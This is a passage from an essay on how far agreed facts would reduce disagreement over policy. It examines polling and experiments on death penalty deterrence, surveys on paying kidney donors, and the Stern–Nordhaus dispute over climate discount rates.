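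Another approach is to look at people who already hold the belief, rather than ask people to imagine holding it. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (2026) reports a survey of 3,554 American adults in July 2026. Of these, 66% favoured the death penalty and 32% opposed it, while 39% thought it deters serious crime and 59% thought it does not. Pew's *Appendix* (2026) shows that 50% of supporters and 17% of opponents believed in deterrence. We can use these figures to estimate roughly how people with each belief divide on the penalty itself, leaving aside the few who gave no answer.

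| Belief | Share of adults | Favour the penalty | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deters serious crime | 39% | about 86% | about 14% |
| It does not | 59% | about 55% | about 45% |

Most people who think the death penalty fails to deter still favour it. The share is close to the 52% who said in 1991 that they would favour it without deterrence, although the questions, pollsters and decades differ. Agreeing that executions do not deter has not settled the matter, because people who hold that view are almost evenly divided on the death penalty. They may disagree about other facts, such as the risk of executing an innocent person, which 73% of all adults think exists. But 90% of supporters say the death penalty is morally justified for crimes like murder, compared with 26% of opponents.

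The 26% of opponents who have no moral objection to executing a murderer as such probably oppose the death penalty for other reasons, perhaps wrongful convictions or unequal treatment of black defendants. Better information on those subjects might change their minds more readily than an answer about deterrence would.

Poll results over time are a weaker guide, because things other than belief in deterrence clearly affected support for the death penalty. According to Gallup, the share of respondents who believed that it deters murder fell from just over 60% in the mid-1980s to 34% in May 2006. Support rose from 72% in 1985 to 80%, then fell to 66% in Pew's 2026 survey. The net fall looks small beside the change in belief, but it was probably larger than six points, because Pew surveys people online, where it finds more support than it does by telephone.

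### Reading the same mixed evidence

An adviser has to convince people of a fact before the fact can change their opinions. The best-known reason to doubt that this will work is an experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, published in 1979. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes it in detail.

The researchers recruited 24 students who favoured capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each group believed the existing evidence supported its view. Every student read about two invented studies, one that supported deterrence and one that did not. One study compared murder rates across states, and the other compared rates within states before and after they adopted the death penalty. For half the students the comparison across states supported deterrence, and for the other half the before-and-after comparison did. Students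 who consistently preferred one method would therefore not always get the answer they liked.

Students on both sides rated whichever study supported their view as the better one, whatever its method. One supporter praised the comparison across states for its "carefully selected group of states" when it favoured deterrence. Another, told that the same method had found no deterrence, complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states". Psychologists call this biased assimilation. The researchers also reported that the two groups' views ended further apart than they began, a result they called attitude polarisation. One might have expected two imperfect, contradictory studies to make the students less sure of their views.

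Other researchers have repeatedly confirmed biased assimilation. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, look harder for ways to refute them, and then judge them weaker. Jonathan Koehler gave people beliefs about two made-up issues and then showed them studies. They rated the studies that agreed with their new beliefs more highly. Nobody could have had a moral stake in a made-up issue, so a prior belief is enough to produce the effect.

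Some of this is reasonable, because two people can judge the same study very differently without either making a mistake. Suppose one reader thinks it 90% likely that executions deter and another thinks it 10% likely. Both assume that half of all such studies are sound and report the truth, and that the other half are flawed and equally likely to find either result. Both then read a study that finds no deterrence. The first reader should now think it 83% likely that the study is flawed, because in their view a sound study would probably have found deterrence. The second should think it only 36% likely.

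The believer should still become less confident in deterrence, dropping from 90% to 75%. If she then reads a similar study that does find deterrence, she should return to 90%. The same two studies should move the sceptic from 10% to about 4% and back to 10%. On these assumptions, mixed evidence gives neither of them a reason to become more extreme. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that under other assumptions, people who read the evidence without bias can still polarise.

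Polarisation has held up much less well than biased assimilation. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarisation when they asked people how much their views on capital punishment had changed, the measure used in the 1979 experiment, but not when they compared people's attitudes before and after reading. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that people seldom move from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence. They argued that some apparent polarisation is people with no settled view forming one.

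Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments to test whether evidence against people's views would cause a backlash, pushing their opinions further from the evidence. They found no backlash. They also repeated the 1979 experiment exactly.

The 1979 study does not show that facts only harden opinion, though many people draw that lesson from it. The students in that study read two weak papers that contradicted each other. An adviser that both sides trusted, and that gave them the same answer, would be much better placed to persuade them about deterrence. Even then, people may accept the answer and keep their view of the death penalty.

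### Moral views that shape factual beliefs

In Pew's figures, 86% of people who believe the death penalty deters crime support it, compared with 55% of those who do not. This gap suggests that beliefs about deterrence influence moral views. But it may instead arise because people who support executions for other reasons come to believe that they deter crime, and people who find them abhorrent come to believe that they don't.

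*What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013) reports three studies of whether moral judgments shape factual beliefs. The studies began with dilemmas based on the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people by killing one. The more participants thought the act wrong in itself, regardless of its consequences, the less likely they were to think it would do any good. This is strange because the story is meant to settle the consequences, and if pushing a man in front of a trolley is wrong in itself, it is wrong whether or not his body would stop it.

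The next study used real policies. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, 1,567 visitors to a website run by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt answered questions about four issues in random order. Conservatives tend to accept two of them, capital punishment and the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, and liberals tend to accept the other two, including embryonic stem-cell research. On both sides, participants who thought a policy wrong in itself expected fewer benefits and more costs from it, and those who thought it acceptable expected the reverse. Moral judgments and expectations matched more closely among people with stronger moral convictions and among those who thought they knew more about the subject.

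That study alone can't show which belief came first, so participants in the third study read an essay arguing either that capital punishment is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral. Their beliefs about its costs and benefits shifted to match the essay's position. The essays didn't discuss costs or benefits, so the moral argument must have changed these factual beliefs.

The experiment does not show that moral views explain the whole correlation. It measured people's beliefs soon after they read the essay, and the visitors to Haidt's website had chosen to answer questions about morality, so they may have been more opinionated than most people. It also does not rule out that factual beliefs influence moral views, and about a third of the death penalty supporters Gallup polled reported such an influence when they said they would change sides.

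Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, explain the effect as a way to escape an uncomfortable choice. People who think executions are wrong but save innocent lives have to give something up, which they can avoid by believing that executions save nobody. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What Is Right Is Right*, add that people who share a moral outlook reinforce these beliefs in one another. Pew's results fit that suggestion. Even among supporters of the death penalty, 59% of Republicans and Republican leaners say it deters crime, compared with 38% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

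Only about 5% of American adults oppose the death penalty and think that it deters crime, while about a third favour it and think that it does not. Many supporters therefore already accept an answer about deterrence that weakens their case, but few opponents do. An opponent who says that execution would be wrong even if it saved lives may well mean it, but she may never have had to choose between that principle and saving lives, because she has always believed that executions save none.

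This makes it hard to predict what would happen if all AI advisers agreed about deterrence. Suppose they agreed that the death penalty does not deter. If factual beliefs drive moral views, people who now believe in deterrence would support the penalty at the same rate as everyone else, and overall support would fall from 66% to about 55%. If moral views entirely drive factual beliefs, those people would accept the correction without changing their views on the penalty, and support would stay at 66%. The actual figure would probably be somewhere in between. In each case, a majority would favour executions and a large minority would oppose them.

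If the advisers agreed instead that executions prevent many murders, the range of possible outcomes would be wider. Support might rise to about 86%, which would greatly reduce disagreement, or it might not rise at all. The outcome would depend mostly on opponents who now think that the penalty doesn't deter murder.

To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to change what people believe and see whether their moral position changes too. In 1972 the Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall predicted that Americans who were well informed about the death penalty would reject it, unless they wanted retribution for its own sake. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010) describes an experiment in which 187 undergraduates read information either for or against the penalty. Opponents became less opposed, while supporters did not change significantly, nearly the reverse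 of Marshall's prediction. The sample was small and included only students. Researchers have since run much larger experiments on correcting beliefs about public policy, some using AI systems to supply the corrections.

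## Paying kidney donors: how many people change sides when the benefit grows

Gallup asked supporters of the death penalty only about the case where it saves no lives. In a study of views on paying kidney donors, three economists gave each respondent the same choice five times, changing the size of the benefit each time.

According to *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019), about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney. The average wait was around four and a half years on dialysis, and several thousand people a year died because no donor was found. A living person can donate one kidney, so some economists propose paying donors. The United States has banned payment since 1984, and Iran is the only country that allows it. Opponents fear that payment would exploit poor donors, or that only rich patients would get kidneys. Some also think it is wrong to put a price on part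 of the body, even if buyer and seller both gain.

Part of this dispute is factual, because nobody knows how many more transplants payment would bring. Gary Becker and Julio Elías estimated in 2007 that payments of $15,000 to $30,000 would clear the waiting list within a few years. Researchers can't test that estimate in a trial while payment is illegal, and payment might discourage some people who now donate for free. As with deterrence, AI advisers might agree only on a wide range of estimates. Elías and colleagues call for pilot schemes because many Americans' opinions depend on how many transplants payment would add.

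### Five choices about one scheme

In late 2017 the economists surveyed an online sample of 2,666 American adults, matched to the population by sex, age, race and education. Everyone first read the same account of kidney failure, the operation and its risks to the donor, the shortage of kidneys, and the ban on paying donors. The economists then randomly assigned each respondent to one of eight payment schemes, which differed in amount ($30,000 or $100,000), form (cash, or a choice of benefits such as tax credits and tuition vouchers) and who paid (a public agency or the patient receiving the kidney). If an agency paid, kidneys would go to patients according to medical urgency, time on the waiting list and similar criteria.

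Each respondent chose five times between the assigned scheme and the current system. In the first choice, the scheme would produce 19,000 transplants a year, roughly the existing number and about half of what patients needed. The number rose in steps to 38,000, enough to meet the whole need. People asked this way might raise their support with the number just to seem consistent, so the economists ran a second survey in which each person saw only one of the five numbers. Support rose with the number in much the same way.

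Across all eight schemes, 57% of respondents supported payment even if it brought no extra transplants, and about 70% supported it if it met the whole need. Most gave the same answer every time.

| Answers as the number of transplants rose | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| For payment at every level | 46% |
| Against payment at every level | 21% |
| Against at first, then for | 18% |
| For at first, then against | 4.5% |
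| No clear pattern | 11% |

Of the 18% who switched to supporting payment, almost 40% did so at the first increase in the benefit, and 15% did so only when the scheme met the whole need for kidneys.

Elias and colleagues describe a person's attitude with the formula Π + ρ*Q*. *Q* is the gain in transplants, ρ is how much the person cares about each unit of gain, and Π is how much they like or dislike everything else about the scheme. The person supports the scheme once the total is above zero. Someone with Π = −6 and ρ = 0.2 therefore has a threshold of 30, because 0.2 × 30 cancels the dislike. People who supported payment at every level like the scheme enough to want it without any gain, though they may also care a great deal about transplants. The value of ρ can also be negative, as it would be for the 4.5% who turned against payment as the numbers rose. Such a person might tolerate a few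 paid donors but dislike the thought of thousands.

### Who pays

Support depended far more on who paid the donor than on how much the donor received. When an agency paid, support rose from 64% with no gain in transplants to 77% with the whole need met. When the patient paid, it rose from 49% to 63%. The economists calculate that it would take a transplant gain of 57 points to offset the gap of about 15 points between agency and patient payment. The largest gain in the survey was 50 points, so on average no gain on offer could make up for having the patient pay. Support did not differ reliably between payments of $30,000 and $100,000, or between cash and other forms of payment.

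Respondents objected to payment by patients mainly because they thought it unfair to patients. Some of this objection may come from a factual disagreement about who would get a kidney, because the researchers did not explain in the main survey how kidneys would be allocated when patients paid. They explained the rule in a smaller follow-up survey, and support was, if anything, slightly lower.

The share of respondents who looked like absolute opponents, rejecting payment at every level of benefit, also depended on who paid. Elias, Lacetera and Macis report in their *Appendix for Paying for Kidneys?* that this share was 10% to 18% under the four schemes in which an agency paid and 26% to 30% under the four in which patients paid. Many people who would refuse one scheme at any level of benefit would evidently accept another, so they opposed that particular way of paying donors.

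### A dollar to back up an answer

People may say things they don't mean in a survey when nothing depends on their answers. The economists therefore told respondents that they would report the results to members of Congress. They also offered most respondents an extra dollar for letting the researchers give a dollar to the American Transplant Foundation, which supports allowing more forms of compensation for donors. Respondents who refused the donation gave up the extra dollar.

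Among people who had opposed payment at every level, 21.4% took the offer, compared with 42.9% of the other respondents. The gap suggests that the survey answers reflected something real. But a dollar is a small stake, and most of the other respondents refused it too, so many people must have refused for other reasons, perhaps because they distrusted the offer. Also, about a fifth of the firmest opponents accepted a dollar to fund a cause they had just rejected five times.

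### An earlier experiment with higher thresholds

The same economists had run a similar experiment before. For *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions* (2016), Elias, Lacetera and Macis recruited 2,918 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents compared the current unpaid system with two in which donors received $20,000, either from a public agency or from the patient. They rated how objectionable they found each system, then read how many kidneys each would supply and chose one.

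The economists estimated from these choices that the median respondent would accept payment by an agency if it raised the annual supply by 6 percentage points, or about 2,000 kidneys. The median respondent would accept payment by patients only if supply rose by 30 points, or about 10,000 kidneys, which would cut the shortage by more than half.

The 2019 results imply much lower thresholds. With an agency paying, 64% were in favour even with no gain, so the median respondent needed none. With patients paying, support began at 49% and would have passed half at a gain of about 4 points if it rose evenly. The studies used different samples and presented the choice differently, and the 2016 figures come from a statistical model of choices among three systems. Asking people to rate a system's morality first explains little of the difference, because the economists tried this on half of the 2019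 sample and it lowered support by only about 4 points. Both experiments found that people require a larger gain when the patient pays. The gain at which a typical person changes sides seems to depend heavily on how researchers ask, so it probably isn't a fixed feature of public opinion.

### The chance that two people disagree

We can measure how much disagreement a settled fact would remove by comparing, before and after, the probability that two people picked at random take different sides. If a share *p* supports a policy, this probability is 2*p*(1 − *p*), because the chance that the first person supports it and the second opposes it is *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely. It is zero when everyone agrees and peaks at 50% when opinion is evenly split. The support figures below come from the appendix by Elias and colleagues, and the last column applies the formula to them.

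| Gain in transplants (points of annual need) | Support for payment | Chance that two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.2% | 49.0% |
| 14 | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| 25 | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| 38 | 68.0% | 43.5% |
| 50 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

Even the largest gain any scheme could achieve removes only about 7 points of disagreement out of 49. Meeting the whole need lowers the chance of disagreement from 50% to 47% if patients pay, and from 46% to 35% if an agency pays. As with the bullet in Denver, choosing a better option can reduce disagreement more than agreeing about the effects of a bad one.

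These figures compare cases in which everyone accepts the same fact, but people in the real dispute start with different beliefs. Suppose half expect no gain from payment, half expect it to meet the whole need, and their beliefs are unrelated to their values. Support would be about 64% and the chance of disagreement 46%. If advisers persuaded everyone that payment would meet the whole need, the chance of disagreement would fall to 42%. If they persuaded everyone that payment would achieve nothing, it would rise to 49%, because some people who support payment for the sake of the transplants would stop doing so, leaving the two sides closer in size.

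Some of the disagreement would remain whatever the answer about transplants. In a random pair, there is about a 19% chance (2 × 0.46 × 0.21) that one person supported payment at every level and the other opposed it at every level. That is nearly half of the 42% chance that a random pair disagrees at the largest gain.

The measure doesn't account for how strongly people feel. It counts a reluctant yes the same as an enthusiastic one, and a mild objection the same as outrage. In the survey, strength of feeling differed between groups. People who opposed payment at every level were about 50% more likely to leave a comment at the end than people who always supported it. Among those who changed from opposing payment to supporting it, moral objections weakened as the number of transplants rose, so a dispute can become milder before anyone changes sides. The formula also pairs people at random,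 while in politics the people who argue are often the ones who care most.

The remaining 42% is not all value disagreement either. The survey fixed only the number of transplants, so respondents could still differ over whether most sellers would be poor or how donors would fare afterwards. Some of the 11% with no clear pattern may not have been paying attention, and the formula counts their answers as disagreement too. Moral views do seem to matter a great deal. The features of a scheme, the transplant gain and respondents' backgrounds together explained 5% of the variation in support, and adding respondents' ratings of the scheme's fairness, respect for dignity and so on raised this to 30%. But people who dislike a scheme for any reason will probably rate it as unfair, so the ratings may partly reflect the opposition they are supposed to explain.

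### Opposition that no benefit would change

A person who opposes payment at all five levels may accept it for a benefit larger than any on the scale, or may oppose it whatever the benefit. For kidneys, this difference matters little in practice, because a scheme cannot do better than supply everyone who needs one. The possible benefits of other policies have no such obvious limit, so it matters whether the opposition is absolute.

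*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) surveyed a sample of Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed attention checks. Respondents said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Those who answered yes to both were classed as absolute opponents. After 56 people were excluded for contradictory answers, 64% of the sample opposed genetic modification and 46% opposed it absolutely, which means 71% of opponents were absolute. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, a later survey by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, found that an even higher share of opponents were absolute in Germany (87.4%) and France (93.1%).

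On these numbers, capable advisers could make the dispute over genetically modified crops more evenly balanced, even though the scientific consensus is that these crops are no more dangerous than conventionally bred ones. With 36% in support, the chance that two people disagree is 46%. If accurate information persuaded every opponent except the absolute ones, support would reach 54% and the chance of disagreement would rise to 50%. If half of the absolute opponents also relented, support would be 77% and the chance would fall to 35%. A forecast therefore depends largely on whether people who call their opposition absolute would stick to it.

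### Do absolute opponents mean it?

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think that most do not. In *No Absolutism Here* (2016), they point out that the people who agreed with the statement also believe that genetically modified food is harmful, so answering the question requires them to imagine a world they consider impossible. They compare it with asking whether child prostitution should be banned however great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, and nearly all of them would do so because they think it harms children. Gray and Schein call the result "empty absolutism", in which people describe their own reasoning incorrectly.

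They also reanalysed the survey data and found that perceived risk was the strongest predictor of absolute opponents' support for restricting the food. It was a somewhat stronger predictor among them than among other people, though it should have had no bearing on their support if they really ignored consequences. Disgust, which Scott and colleagues had emphasised, did not reliably predict absolute opponents' support once the analysis took account of risk and anger.

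Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2016), in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*, replied that the right comparison is between absolute opponents and other opponents. On their analysis, disgust counted 2.7 times as much as perceived risk in distinguishing the two. That may well explain who claims to be an absolute opponent, but it leaves open whether such a person would relent. Gray and Schein's finding doesn't settle this either, because people who already think a practice wrong may come to believe that it is dangerous, just as the essays on capital punishment led readers to change their beliefs about its costs and benefits. Correcting that belief might then leave their opposition unchanged.

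A more direct test is to challenge people's answers. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, interviewed 50 students about 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or testing cosmetics on baby rabbits. In 57% of their answers, the students said that no benefit could make the act acceptable. When the interviewer asked them to think of a benefit that would, they did so for about half of the acts they had ruled out. But they withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers, so many apparently kept the rule despite having thought of an exception. In other experiments in the series, people were less likely to insist on an absolute rule when the harm was small or improbable. Baron and Leshner conclude that such values are open to challenge. Their results support this, though the interviews suggest that people rarely change their answers after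 one challenge.

Scott and colleagues tried something similar in a pilot study of 355 Mechanical Turk workers. Some rated ten arguments for genetically modified food, including that it could prevent blindness among the world's poor, before answering the questions about absolute opposition. The rest answered the questions first. Absolute opponents made up 29% of those who had read the arguments and 35% of those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to show that strong arguments do not reliably shift absolute opposition, though the researchers took the result as a sign of this. If the two groups were about equal in size, the results are compatible with anything from a slight increase in absolute opposition to a fall of around 16 points, which would be nearly half of the absolute opponents.

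Behaviour also suggests some flexibility. Many packaged foods in the United States contain genetically modified corn or soybeans, so Scott and colleagues think it likely that many opponents eat them routinely, perhaps without knowing. Baron and Leshner anticipated this kind of evidence, arguing that people who find they have broken their own rule may regret the act and keep the rule.

The kidney survey provides indirect evidence on the same point. Its respondents reacted to particular numbers of transplants, and about half of those who opposed payment when it brought no gain still opposed it when it met the whole need. By comparison, 71% of opponents of genetically modified food said in advance that they would oppose it whatever the benefit. The gap may be due to the different issues rather than the form of the question, but it is what one would expect if people exaggerate how absolute their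 opposition is until someone names a benefit.

An adviser's effect also depends on what it talks about. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* defends the view that people oppose genetically modified food because they think it unsafe and of little value. If so, accurate information would be the obvious remedy. But in a conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) reported that the opposition responds specifically to arguments that counter the moral objections. If they are right, an adviser that corrected only beliefs about risk would persuade few of these opponents. An adviser that argued about whether the practice is wrong might persuade more, but it would be doing something other than settling the facts.

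## Climate economics: shared models, different weights on future people

The extra transplants in the kidney survey would come within a few years, but most of the benefit of cutting greenhouse gas emissions will go to people not yet born. Two people who agree on the size of that benefit can therefore still disagree about how much to pay for it now. This disagreement is unusually clear among climate economists, because they have to put the weight they give the future into their models as a number.

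In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change for the UK government. He called for global emissions to peak within 10 to 20 years and to fall about a quarter by 2050, at a cost of about 1% of world output. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built one of the first models to combine the climate and the economy, recommended modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. They drew on broadly similar climate science. Dietz and Stern (2008) write in *Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change* that the review's model predicts damage at a given temperature close to the middle of the range from other models. Stern and Nordhaus differed much more over the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses present value for each year it is delayed.

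### The Ramsey rule

Economists often work out the discount rate from a formula that comes from a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The first term of the discount rate r is δ (delta), the rate of pure time preference, which is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year it is delayed, just because it comes later. At 1.5% a year, the welfare of someone living in 100 years counts about 23% as much as that of someone living now. Dietz and Stern say that, for climate policy, δ is largely discrimination by date of birth. They point out that at 2%, someone born in 1972 would count twice as much as someone born in 2007.

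Stern set δ at 0.1% rather than zero because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. That rate implies about a 10% chance of extinction in a century. So even the most clearly ethical term in the formula depends partly on a factual estimate.

The last term, g, is the yearly growth in consumption per person. It is a forecast, and so factual.

The remaining term, η (eta), sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as the person who gets it becomes richer. Suppose Alice has five times Bob's income. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth five times as much to Bob as to Alice, and if η is 2, it is worth 25 times as much. Someone who accepts an η of 2 should be willing to take a dollar from Alice to help Bob even if 96% of it is lost. Dietz and Stern think this is more concern for equality than most current policies show.

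Since people in the future will probably be richer than we are, a high η counts against spending money on them. If incomes grow 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as we are, and if η is 2, an extra dollar for them is worth about as much as two cents for us. A person can therefore favour a high discount rate out of concern for the poor.

It is unclear whether η is ethical or factual. Some economists treat it as a judgement about inequality, while others estimate it from what people or governments do. In the standard model, it also measures dislike of risk. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) note in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* that combining inequality and risk in one number makes it hard to interpret. A single value of η cannot represent the views of someone who strongly dislikes risk but does not mind inequality.

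| Term | Stern | Nordhaus | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ, pure time preference | 0.1% | 1.5% | Ethical for Stern, while Nordhaus fits it to market data |
| η, loss of value with wealth | 1 | 2 | Disputed |
| g, growth per person | 1.3% | 2% | Factual |
| r, the discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% | Follows from the other three |

### A million dollars of damage

At Stern's rate, it is worth paying about $249,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years, compared with about $4,700 at Nordhaus's. Nordhaus's rate falls over time as growth slows. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts his long-term rate at 4.5%, which the formula gives with growth of 1.5%. At that rate, preventing the damage is worth about $12,000 today, still a twentieth of Stern's figure.

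Part of the gap comes from the growth forecasts, which AI advisers might be able to agree on. The table shows what each man's values would imply under each forecast.

| Values | Growth of 1.3% | Growth of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's (δ = 0.1%, η = 1) | $249,000 | $125,000 |
| Nordhaus's (δ = 1.5%, η = 2) | $18,000 | $4,700 |

Stern's figure was about 53 times Nordhaus's. If both had accepted growth of 1.3%, it would have been 14 times Nordhaus's, and if both had accepted 2%, 26 times. Agreeing on the growth forecast would have narrowed the gap considerably but still left a large one.

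A more surprising forecast, such as warming so destructive that people become poorer by 0.5% a year for a century, would have a greater effect. Nordhaus's values would then give a discount rate of only 0.5% (1.5 − 2 × 0.5), making the $1 million of damage worth about $607,000 today. That is more than Stern's values imply under his own growth forecast. Dietz and Stern similarly criticize the usual method for taking the path of growth as given, when severe warming could change it. However, only three of the 181 experts who gave Drupp and colleagues a growth forecast expected consumption to shrink.

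### Stern's rate in Nordhaus's model

In a 2007 review of Stern's work, Nordhaus tested how much the discount rate mattered by putting Stern's values into his own model, DICE. With Nordhaus's values, the model's best policy for 2015 was a tax of about $35 per tonne of carbon, which would cut emissions by 14%. With Stern's, it was about $360, which would cut them by 53%. Nordhaus kept the same climate science and damage estimates, so the tenfold difference came from the discounting.

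Nordhaus then kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to about 3, so that the model would again match the returns that investors receive. The best tax fell almost to its original level, because 0.1 + 3 × 1.8 also comes to 5.5. Agreeing that all generations count equally would therefore not have settled the dispute, since someone who holds that view can still end up with Nordhaus's policy if they care enough about inequality.

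Nordhaus also gave an example to show that Stern's values have strange results. Suppose scientists find a wrinkle in the climate system that will reduce consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200, forever. On Stern's assumptions, people today should be willing to give up 56% of a whole year's consumption to remove it. This is because more than 80% of all the weight falls on people who live after 2200 when δ is 0.1%, compared with only about 6% when δ is 1.5%. Dietz and Stern accept that their values put a very high weight on the future, and that there is a plausible ethical case for a higher η.

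The example is uncomfortable for Stern, but a higher δ is uncomfortable too. If δ is 1.5%, one person's suffering now counts as much as the same suffering in each of about 20 people 200 years from now.

### Reading the rate from markets

Nordhaus started from the return on capital, which he put at roughly 5.5% a year, and chose values of δ and η that would make the formula reproduce it. He was not claiming that people matter less if they are born later.

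Nordhaus reasoned that climate spending competes with other investments. Suppose a government spends $249,000 to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years, which Stern's discount rate would justify. If it invested the money at 5.5% instead, it would have about $53 million by then, enough to pay for the damage many times over. He also objected to economists choosing a rate for the whole world, and accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

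The investment argument is strong if someone really will invest the money, leave it alone for a century and then give it to the people who suffer the damage. Otherwise, it is little use to them that they could have been compensated. Dietz and Stern also object that market returns generally leave out the environmental damage that investments cause, and that there is very little market information about investments lasting 100 years or more. Their main objection is that people saving for their own old age are not deciding what their generation owes to later ones, so no market reveals the answer. Stern (2014) added in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2* that his critics had underestimated the possible damage.

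It is also unclear which market to look at. Drupp and colleagues cite an average real return on government bonds of about 1.8% a year since 1900. At that rate, the $1 million of damage is worth about $168,000 today, which is much closer to Stern's figure than to Nordhaus's. Bonds are the better guide if the benefits of climate spending don't depend on how the economy does, and even more so if the benefits are largest when people are poor. If they are largest when people are rich, a higher rate is appropriate. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate, but he thought economists were much less sure of the right interest rate than they usually admit.

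Advisers could help with this part of the dispute by estimating how climate damage is likely to relate to growth. They could not show that Stern ought to take bond investors' preferences into account. Beckerman and Hepburn think market rates have limited moral authority, but they also see a danger in relying on rates chosen by "elites or philosopher kings".

### How risk and ethics combine

Stern and Nordhaus also treated uncertainty differently. Many models used a single best guess for warming, while Stern's team ran theirs many times with different assumptions, including some in which the climate changed abruptly and catastrophically. Dietz and Stern changed the values and the treatment of risk separately, and report the resulting cost of unchecked climate change as a permanent loss of average consumption per person.

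| Values | Ignoring risk | Taking risk into account |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 1.5%, η = 2 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| δ = 0.1%, η = 1 | 3.5% | 10.9% |

Dietz and Stern conclude that neither risk nor ethics alone can explain why their estimate is so much higher than their critics'. Most of the worst outcomes are far in the future, so they matter much more to people who give the future a lot of weight.

Learning about the risks can therefore push people with different values further apart. The gap between the two rows is about 3 points without risk and nearly 10 with it. Whether they would also disagree about policy depends on its cost. If a policy cost 2% of consumption and prevented all of the damage, people with Stern's values would favour it and people with the other values would oppose it, whether or not they considered risk. If the same policy cost 0.8%, the second group would oppose it until they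 learned about the risk, and then both groups would favour it.

The difference between the columns is partly about values too, since it depends on how much one dislikes risk.

### Two per cent, for different reasons

Drupp and colleagues wanted to know whether economists in general were as divided as Stern and Nordhaus. In 2014 they wrote to 627 researchers who had published on discounting in leading journals, and 185 answered the numerical questions. These covered each term in the Ramsey rule, the rate each expert would recommend for public projects with effects over more than 100 years, and the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending.

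The recommended rates ran from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. More than three-quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. Even within that range, the choice of rate makes a sevenfold difference over 100 years. The $1 million of damage is worth about $370,000 today at 1% and about $52,000 at 3%.

The experts agreed less about the reasons. The most common answer for δ was zero, and 38% of experts gave 0.1% or less, but the median was 0.5% and the highest was 8%. Their values for η ran from 0 to 5. Drupp and colleagues also asked how much weight governments should give to justice towards future generations and how much to forecasts of financial returns. Most experts thought both mattered, and the average weight on justice was about 62%. The weights experts chose were closely related to the rates they recommended. The researchers estimate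 that an expert who cared only about returns would recommend a rate 2 percentage points higher than one who cared only about justice.

Most of the experts did not follow the Ramsey rule either. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own figures into it, the results averaged about 3.5%, while the rates the experts recommended averaged 2.3%. Many of the experts commented on things the formula leaves out, such as uncertainty about growth and the increasing scarcity of nature. The survey may not represent all economists, since 70% of those invited gave no figures before it closed, and the selection probably left out many from poorer countries. But the researchers found no consistent bias when they compared the results with late answers.

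Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, later surveyed philosophers who had worked on discounting and found strong support for a similar figure, 2%. When they put the two groups' views into a recent version of DICE, both led to climate policies in line with the United Nations targets. The philosophers differed from the economists about how ethics should enter the calculation. One argued that people may, and sometimes must, give more weight to those nearer and dearer to them. Others wanted models to include moral considerations that a discount rate cannot express.

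Only 29 philosophers took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, so the exact figure should not carry much weight. Ben Groom, one of the researchers, says in the University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations* that the agreement will help build support for new US government guidance. That is reasonable, because governments can choose a discount rate without a complete theory of justice.

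But this agreement, like Ann and Ben's about the life-saving policy, may not last if the facts change. Suppose Carol's δ is zero and her η is 1.25, while David's δ is 2% and his η is zero, so he counts a dollar the same whoever gets it. If they expect growth of 1.6%, both recommend a rate of 2%. If advisers then persuade them that growth will be only 0.8%, Carol's rate falls to 1% and David's stays at 2%. She would now pay $370,000 to prevent the $1 million of damage, and he would still pay $138,000.

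### Newer estimates of the damage

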